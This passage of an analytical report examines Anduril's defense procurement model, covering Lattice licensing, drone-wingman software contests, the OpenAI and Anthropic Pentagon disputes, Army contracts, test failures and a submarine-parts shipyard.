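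The Pentagon could probably get most of this saving by owning the interfaces, which would be much less expensive than owning the code. The government would define how a sensor describes a drone and how a command program gives an order, and companies could keep the software in between. The vendor would keep most of what it developed privately, and the Pentagon would avoid the problem of Company A. Owning the interfaces doesn't help if the vendor goes bankrupt or refuses to make a repair. To guard against that, commercial buyers sometimes have a third party hold the source code and release it if the supplier fails. This seems a reasonable compromise for software that a base needs to defend itself.

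Full ownership also has drawbacks that its supporters can underestimate. The Pentagon would have to employ people able to maintain the code. It would also have to ask for delivery of the code, which is a separate contract item from the rights to it. According to Anduril, the government has sometimes bought the rights to source code without getting the code.

### How open is Lattice?

Anduril offers outside companies a free development kit for connecting their products to Lattice. Under the kit's licence, dated 14 April 2025, developers own the applications they write. They may also write software for competing platforms, but not with Anduril's kit.

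The other terms heavily favor Anduril. Developers may use the kit only for products compatible with Anduril's technology, and Anduril alone decides what counts as compatible. They may not reverse engineer it or use it to build a rival kit. Anduril can revoke the licence, change the kit without notice in ways that break existing applications, or stop offering it. It can also end the agreement if it decides the kit no longer makes commercial sense. Anduril's *The Lattice API* separately warns that interfaces still in testing may change without notice.

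Much of this is ordinary for a software company, and phone makers impose similar terms on app developers. The licence excludes services that Anduril provides under separate written agreements, so the Pentagon may have negotiated better terms. But a neutral standard would not carry these terms. The manifesto called for interfaces and "Government-defined or industry-defined open protocols", whereas Anduril itself defines the Lattice interfaces that it publishes for others to build on.

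This began to matter more in 2026, when a military task force on small drones chose Lattice as its common command software under an $87 million order. Vincent (2026), in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, describes the effect at a September exercise in Arizona, where at least 20 vendors each had to feed their sensor and targeting data directly into Lattice. In earlier exercises, the customer typically had its own copy of Lattice and brought in systems to connect to it. This time the test organization had the software, and the vendors connected their systems to it.

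Robert Fletcher, who leads a sensor team at the test site, said the aim was "plug-and-play" equipment that the military can buy and move around freely. That would help the Pentagon, because if every radar works with Lattice, it can easily replace a bad one and doesn't have to depend on any one radar company. But each new vendor also makes Lattice harder to replace, since it adds another connection that someone would have to rebuild. The military has therefore become more dependent on Anduril while reducing its dependence on twenty other suppliers.

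### Two sets of software on one aircraft

The Air Force has done this differently with its drone wingmen, unmanned jets such as Anduril's Fury that are meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. It buys the aircraft and the "mission autonomy", the software that flies the mission, under separate contracts, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*.

In February 2026 the program chose Anduril's competitor Shield AI as a software supplier, according to *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider* (Singsit, 2026). By March the Fury was flying with both Lattice and Shield AI's software, Hivemind. The clearest account of those flights comes from a personal blog, The Bitcoin Pulse (2026), so the details deserve some caution, but they fit the modular architecture that the Air Force designed to let software companies compete for a place on the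 same aircraft.

Mehta and Marrow (2026) reported in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* that the software contest was still open in June, when the Air Force picked the two companies to build the first aircraft. Novelly (2026) reported in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* that six other companies were competing in the contest.

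The wingman program is good evidence that the Pentagon can buy a finished product from Anduril without accepting Anduril's software. This required the buyer to decide early that it would control how the aircraft and software connect. The aircraft has flown with two software programs, but that doesn't prove that switching is easy, since each combination of aircraft and software needs testing, and software well adapted to the aircraft may perform better. Still, the threat to replace Anduril's software is more credible here than at the base in Arizona. The government had already concluded that only Anduril could do one small Army job connecting Lattice to another system.

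### The OpenAI partnership

On 4 December 2024, Anduril and OpenAI announced they would work together on counter-drone systems. They would "explore" how OpenAI's models could combine urgent information, reduce the burden on operators and give them a better picture of what was happening. OpenAI would train models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations. The companies did not disclose financial terms, and they did not specify in the announcement who would own the trained models or whether the Pentagon could use them without Lattice.

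An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One that OpenAI's models would help turn masses of data into something operators and analysts could use (*Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, 2024). That suggests the models would be used after Lattice has merged the sensor reports. A language model could summarize an attack or explain why a track looks suspicious. It is less obviously suited to calculating a drone's position from radar returns, which specialized software already does quickly.

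Until January 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its models for "military or warfare" and "weapons development", according to Futurism. It then dropped the general ban and began offering cybersecurity tools to the Pentagon. A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the Anduril partnership was consistent with the company's policies, and managers told employees that it covered only defensive systems.

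Some OpenAI employees were not satisfied. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarizes internal messages seen by the Washington Post, in which staff asked how the company would stop the military from using the technology against piloted aircraft. One employee accused OpenAI of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker. Executives replied that democratic governments should have the best technology and that authoritarian states would develop military AI anyway. Some employees pointed out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies, while others supported the deal.

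The announcement of the OpenAI partnership gave reason to ask about piloted aircraft, because it listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats that American forces face, even though it limited the work to drones and "other aerial devices". Lattice uses the same kind of record for a drone, a vehicle or a person on camera, so a tool that helps an operator assess one kind of track could probably help with the others. The companies promised to limit the work to countering drones, but the announcement gave no technical means of enforcing that limit.

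Two years later, neither company appears to have shown publicly that the partnership has produced anything now used in the field. Vincent's report from the Arizona exercise, where Lattice handled all the data, doesn't mention OpenAI. The companies may have results they cannot discuss, but for now the partnership adds no measurable evidence to the case for Lattice.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that OpenAI also joined a team in a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, in which its models would translate spoken commands into digital instructions. In 2026 OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which limits it to cloud computing. It says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it will not put models on "edge devices", or computers in the field, because someone might use them in autonomous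 lethal weapons. That agreement is separate from the Anduril partnership, but if OpenAI applied the same limit there, its models could not run on a typical edge device such as a sensor tower guarding a remote base, though they could still advise a command post with a good connection.

### When the seller sets conditions

A missile maker has no say in where the Pentagon fires the missiles it buys, but makers of AI models sometimes want a say in how the Pentagon uses their models. In February 2026, this led to an open break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

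The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "all lawful uses" of their products. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026), President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out.

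Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reports that officials dismissed the limits as philosophical and "woke". A better argument for their position is that Congress and the president, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for how the military fights. A commander also needs to know before an operation that the software will work, and cannot stop to negotiate over whether a mission falls within the supplier's terms.

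Anthropic's leaders worried that the military might use the models where they were unreliable or would endanger lives, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. This concern is partly a manufacturer's warning, like the load limit on a crane, and the manufacturer may well know the limit better than the buyer. The warning fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, where the objection is that the system might work too well. A promise to obey the law is less reassuring if legislators wrote the law before anyone could analyze a whole population's data cheaply.

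OpenAI reached an agreement on the day of Trump's order. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but still got its own limits into the contract. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* lists bans on mass surveillance of Americans, on directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and on certain high-stakes automated decisions. The weapons limit depends on the government's rules, so it would presumably loosen if the Pentagon changed its policy. But OpenAI runs the safety software and can update it, which gives it a practical control that no missile maker has.

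Anduril's preferred ways of selling software would give it similar power over Lattice. A company that provides software as a service can change it, withhold an update or end the service if the contract allows. Anduril may never want to restrict a military operation, but it could use that power in a dispute over price. If Lattice came to rely on OpenAI's models, the Pentagon would also depend on OpenAI's conditions through its contract with Anduril.

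The government gave itself six months to replace Claude. The wingman program suggests that the next such replacement could be quicker if the Pentagon defines how an AI model connects to the rest of a system before it buys either.

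## What the contracts and field results show so far

If Anduril is right, the Pentagon should be able to buy finished products in large numbers, the products should work when troops get them, and investors should pay for most of the development. By December 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence on each point, but much of it comes from Anduril or from officials who chose Anduril, and neither has much reason to dwell on failures.

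### New rules and a $20 billion ceiling

In 2025 the Pentagon adopted much of what Anduril had asked for. In April President Trump told the department to consider commercial products first and to make more use of flexible agreements outside the normal contracting rules. In August it began abolishing its process for approving joint requirements, which could take years. In November Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace program executive officers. Each of the new executives runs a group of related programs and has more freedom to make trade-offs, for example by accepting a less capable weapon that arrives sooner.

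These executive positions partly achieve what Lofgren wanted in 2022, but the executives still can't move money freely between projects. They generally need Congress to approve shifting a large sum from a failing drone to a promising one.

The Army's $20 billion agreement with Anduril in March 2026 is a more direct test of whether the Pentagon will buy finished products. According to Mathews, it lasts five to ten years, combines about 120 to 130 existing orders and uses firm fixed prices for every order. It also lets the Army place new orders much faster. The Army made a similar deal with Palantir a year earlier, with a $10 billion ceiling.

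The Army does not have to spend the $20 billion. Its first new order was for $87 million, less than half a percent of the ceiling. Spending the full amount over ten years would mean $2 billion a year, nearly as much as Anduril's 2025 revenue. Some of that would pay for things the Army was already buying. The agreement is good evidence that the Army expects to keep buying from Anduril, but the ceiling is a poor guide to how much it will buy.

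Other large Anduril awards have a similar gap between the headline figure and the money the government has promised:

| Award | Most the government may pay | Firm commitment at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Army-wide agreement, March 2026 | $20bn | $87m first order |
| Army command network, September 2026 | $1.8bn | $162.8m base period |
| Navy submarine parts, October 2026 | $2.9bn | Payment depends on output |

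### The Army's command network

Through Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army is trying to connect its soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders on one network, with Lattice carrying much of the data. The Army presents NGC2 as a model for its 2025 reforms because officials planned the requirements, funding and contracts together.

Anduril's work on Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) began as paid development. In July 2025 the Army agreed to pay Anduril's team $99.6 million for a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division, according to McMiler (2026), in *Army Taps Anduril for Up to $1.8B NGC2 Data Layer Rollout*. Anduril's Lattice software already existed, so the Army was paying to adapt a product, but this was still quite different from buying one off the shelf.

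Anduril said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks later. Then, in an internal memo of 5 September, the Army technology official Gabriele Chiulli called the system "very high risk" and wrote that "we cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* (Stone, 2025) reports that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. An intruder with one soldier's login might have read classified material without anyone noticing. The network also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities still awaiting assessment.

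Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems. Palantir, one of its partners, said its own platform had no vulnerabilities. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, told Stone that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that the memo also criticized the platform's "governance", so the Army may share some of the blame. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Army teams were scanning new software continuously and reviewing every application before use.

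Anduril's method worked roughly as intended here. The company released an early version, the Army found serious flaws while a single division was testing it, and developers fixed most of them quickly. But access controls and logs are basic features of any system that holds secrets, and the Army should have asked for them before the field test.

The later tests went better. In an exercise in late 2025, the division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives, according to The Washington Times (2025). In May 2026, it ran more than 2,500 devices and 40 applications under simulated cyber and electronic attack (Ceder, 2026, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*). Anduril says the network cut the time needed for artillery fire by 90 percent compared with older systems.

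About 10,000 soldiers took part in a larger test in the Mojave Desert in July. Army leaders called it a success, but Lawrence reports that the hardware performed poorly in the heat and that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. The soldiers' new drones were not yet connected to the network. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the system "functional but not optimized" in Army Times' *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*.

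On 30 September the Army gave Anduril a five-year contract to extend the network's data software to more units, starting with I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. The ceiling is $1.8 billion, but the base period is worth $162.8 million and the rest depends on options the Army may never use. The contract came just over 14 months after the prototype award, which is far quicker than a major weapons program usually moves. The comparison is unfair to those programs, though, because Lattice was already years old at the time of the prototype award.

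Nobody seems to know what the whole network will cost. The Army requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026, and Congress moved to withhold half of that year's funding until the Army explained its plans for buying, testing and fielding the network, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) calls for better cost and schedule information, and MeriTalk reports that the Army had neither a full life-cycle cost estimate nor a detailed schedule of which units would get what. Even at its ceiling, Anduril's contract averages $360 million a year, so most of the money presumably goes elsewhere. A fixed price on each order does little to limit the Army's total cost if it doesn't know how many orders it will need.

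### Crashes, jamming and a fire

In a demonstration over Florida in November 2025, an Air Force plane released an Altius, a winged drone that Anduril sells for surveillance and attack, to see whether it could take flight. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second one spiraled to earth in another test soon afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, which revealed both crashes, reports that the Pentagon announced on the day of the demonstration that it was buying up to $50 million more of the drones.

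The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), published the same week, reported other failures. In May more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice shut down during a Navy test and became a hazard to other vessels. That summer an Anduril counter-drone system crashed and started a 22-acre fire at a California airport, according to Sherwood News's summary.

Anduril says it tests constantly and expects failures. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports the company's account that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. When engineers noticed the launch tube recoiling dangerously in one Altius trial, they stopped, fixed the software and flew two days later. A software fault had also stopped the boats, and Anduril says it fixed the fault before testing resumed. Schimpf responded to the coverage by telling Semafor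 that "this is what happens when you disrupt an industry".

The field results are hard to judge without knowing how often the drones fail. Two crashes would be a failure rate of 1 percent in 200 flights but 20 percent in ten. Reuters could not find out how many Altius tests had failed. Anduril told Reuters that the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results.

Anduril is right that testing involves failure, and a company that pays for its own crashes has a strong incentive to learn from them. But it was already describing the Altius as battle-ready, had shipped hundreds of drones to Ukraine, and had begun deliveries to Taiwan. The product model is supposed to spare the buyer the risks of development, but if a drone still needs fixing after delivery, the buyer carries some of those risks.

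The war in Ukraine is the toughest test Anduril's products have had, and the early results were poor. The company sent about 40 of its small Ghost reconnaissance helicopters, but Russian jamming defeated many of their flight plans. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood the jamming and the terrain. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming, and later acknowledged that the Altius had struggled too.

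Anduril's next steps are probably the best evidence for its approach. The company says it kept engineers in Ukraine at its own expense, redesigned the Ghost based on soldiers' feedback and delivered a new model, the Ghost X, in December 2023. A contractor working to a specification might have spent that time waiting for a new requirement. The Ghost X has also had problems, including a crash near soldiers at an exercise in Germany in January 2025 that Anduril traced to a rotor. A U.S. Army spokesman told Reuters that the drone performed strongly in heat and at altitude but had power problems in extreme cold.

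Luckey says the Altius has destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". Ukraine's armed forces would not comment, citing secrecy laws. Britain's defense ministry, which arranged a £30 million purchase for Ukraine, said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied. The Altius makes up a small share of Ukraine's drones. Ukraine's deputy prime minister said in November 2024 that the country had sent a million drones to the front that year, 96 percent of them Ukrainian-made.

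### Contests, and purchases without one

Anduril has won at least one competition of the kind it recommends. In October 2025 it beat other companies to supply fire control for the Army's counter-drone defenses. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) says the selection followed a test in realistic conditions. The Army's announcement does not name the losers or give scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the competition was.

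The drone wingman program is more informative because the Air Force kept two aircraft makers in it. It picked Anduril and General Atomics, an older drone manufacturer, to build test aircraft in April 2024, and gave both production work in June 2026. Anduril's Fury first flew in October 2025, a year and a half after the first award (Cushman, 2025, *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*). That is fast for a jet, but General Atomics' aircraft first flew about two months earlier, in August 2025 (General Atomics, *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*). Much of the speed may therefore have come from the program, which used simple aircraft and had two companies competing, and less from anything specific to Anduril.

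The Marine Corps bought Anduril's Pulsar-Lite, a compact drone jammer, without holding a competition. In September 2026, it paid $15.7 million to put the jammers on its amphibious vehicles, with deliveries starting in January. *Marine Corps awards Anduril nearly $16M for Pulsar-Lite EW system* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that officials cited an "urgent need" and called Pulsar-Lite the "only solution" that fit the vehicle's limits on space, weight and power.

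The Pulsar purchase follows the product model more closely than the contests do. Anduril had announced the jammer before the Marines said they wanted it, and Special Operations Command was already using it. But the company that develops a product first may well be the only one with something to sell when an urgent need arises, so private development can make purchases less competitive, at least until rivals catch up. Reduced competition hardly matters for a $15.7 million purchase, but it would matter a great deal if the Marines later ordered jammers for every vehicle they own without considering competitors again.

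The Army's command network started with two suppliers but now has one for its most important part, the data software. Anduril and Lockheed Martin built parallel systems for nearly a year, each working with a different Army division. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that the Army chose Anduril's data software, Lattice, for both in June 2026. Lockheed now helps install it. Choosing one supplier after a long trial is sensible, and a network needs a common way to exchange data. But now that Lattice is the standard, the Army will find it difficult to maintain a credible alternative.

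In November 2026 Steckman urged the Pentagon to split major weapons orders among competing suppliers, according to a Dow Jones report cited in *Anduril says Wall Street is next* (Salley, 2026). The proposal fits the manifesto, and also suits a company trying to take business from larger rivals. Splitting an order costs more because the Pentagon pays for two production lines and each makes fewer units. It probably works best for drones and missiles, which the Pentagon needs in large numbers and whose production could otherwise be stopped by a single factory fire. Anduril has said that no single company should control every element of the Army's command system, but it hasn't proposed sharing the data layer.

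### Whose money is at risk

Anduril's investors are taking risks. Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*, citing The Information, reports that the company expected about $4.3 billion in revenue and about $1 billion in losses in 2026, and no profit until 2030. It had raised more than $6 billion and was raising another $4 billion. Anduril hopes to go public within two years but had filed nothing with regulators by mid-November, so outsiders must rely on leaks and the company's own statements for information about its finances.

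The government has also paid for a good deal of development. Besides the $99.6 million that Anduril and its partners share for the command network, the Army agreed to pay $159 million for the first prototypes of a night-vision and mixed-reality headset. The Pentagon put $14.3 million into Anduril's rocket-motor production alongside $75 million from the company, according to NAM's *How Anduril Is Transforming Defense Technology*. These three deals come to about $273 million of public money, less than a third of what Luckey says Anduril has put into the Fury and its factory alone. The claim that Anduril mostly spends its own money is therefore plausible, but there is no public total for either side's spending.

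Private money doesn't guarantee quick results. WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech* reports that the rocket-motor plant in Mississippi already seemed to be behind schedule when an igniter burned a young engineer's hand. Arsenal-1, the Ohio factory that Brose announced to Congress, has gone better and began production in July 2026. By October it had just over 300 workers, compared with the 4,008 the state projected by 2035.

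Mathews warns that a costly mistake on a fixed-price order could hurt both Anduril and the Army units that depend on it. The Pentagon could let a small drone company fail and buy from someone else, but it would probably have to offer better terms or a rescue to the company whose software runs its command network. The government would therefore bear more of Anduril's risk as the company becomes more successful.

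### The Maryland shipyard

In October 2026 Anduril announced Arsenal-2, a $3.7 billion shipyard near Baltimore that will make large parts for the Navy's Virginia-class attack submarines. The Navy will pay up to $2.9 billion for what the yard produces. Brose described this as "the government buying the results" (Gomes and Tiwary, *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production*, 2026). The yard should begin work in 2030 and send its parts to the two companies that assemble the submarines (MarineLink, *US Navy, Anduril Unveil $6.6B Shipyard Plan for Submarine Parts Production*, 2026).

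The payment terms follow Anduril's principles closely. The Navy should owe nothing under the contract if the yard doesn't produce anything. Anduril is also betting on later orders, because the contract would not return the $3.7 billion even if the Navy paid the full $2.9 billion and the parts cost nothing to make.

Submarine hull sections are a poor fit for Anduril's model. They have to match the Navy's existing design exactly, so Anduril will be building to a specification for one customer, on the kind of enormous vessel that Schimpf and Luckey had said the model doesn't suit. Anduril may prove good at this, but success would be stronger evidence of its manufacturing skill than of the case for private development.

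President Trump said the government would have a stake of about 40 percent in the shipyard, according to Williams (2026), *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*. That figure may come from the Navy's $2.9 billion, which is 44 percent of the combined $6.6 billion, but a customer doesn't normally acquire part of a factory by paying for its output. If the government does own 40 percent, taxpayers will share the losses if the yard fails and get back part of the profit if it overcharges the Navy. Officials would also have a reason to send work there when another yard might do it better.

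### Luckey's role in Project Meridian

Around the start of October 2026, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of automated and AI-powered weapons, with roles for Luckey and Elon Musk. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reports the concern that Anduril and Musk's company SpaceX could benefit from the study's recommendations.

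This can be a problem even if Luckey acts in good faith. He has argued for years that the Pentagon should buy more autonomous weapons from companies that develop them privately, and he presumably believes it. A study that reached the same conclusion would help Anduril even if it never mentioned the company. The Pentagon needs advice from people who have built these weapons, and few have built as many kinds as Anduril. But it could call Luckey and his competitors as witnesses and leave the recommendations to people who don't sell the weapons.
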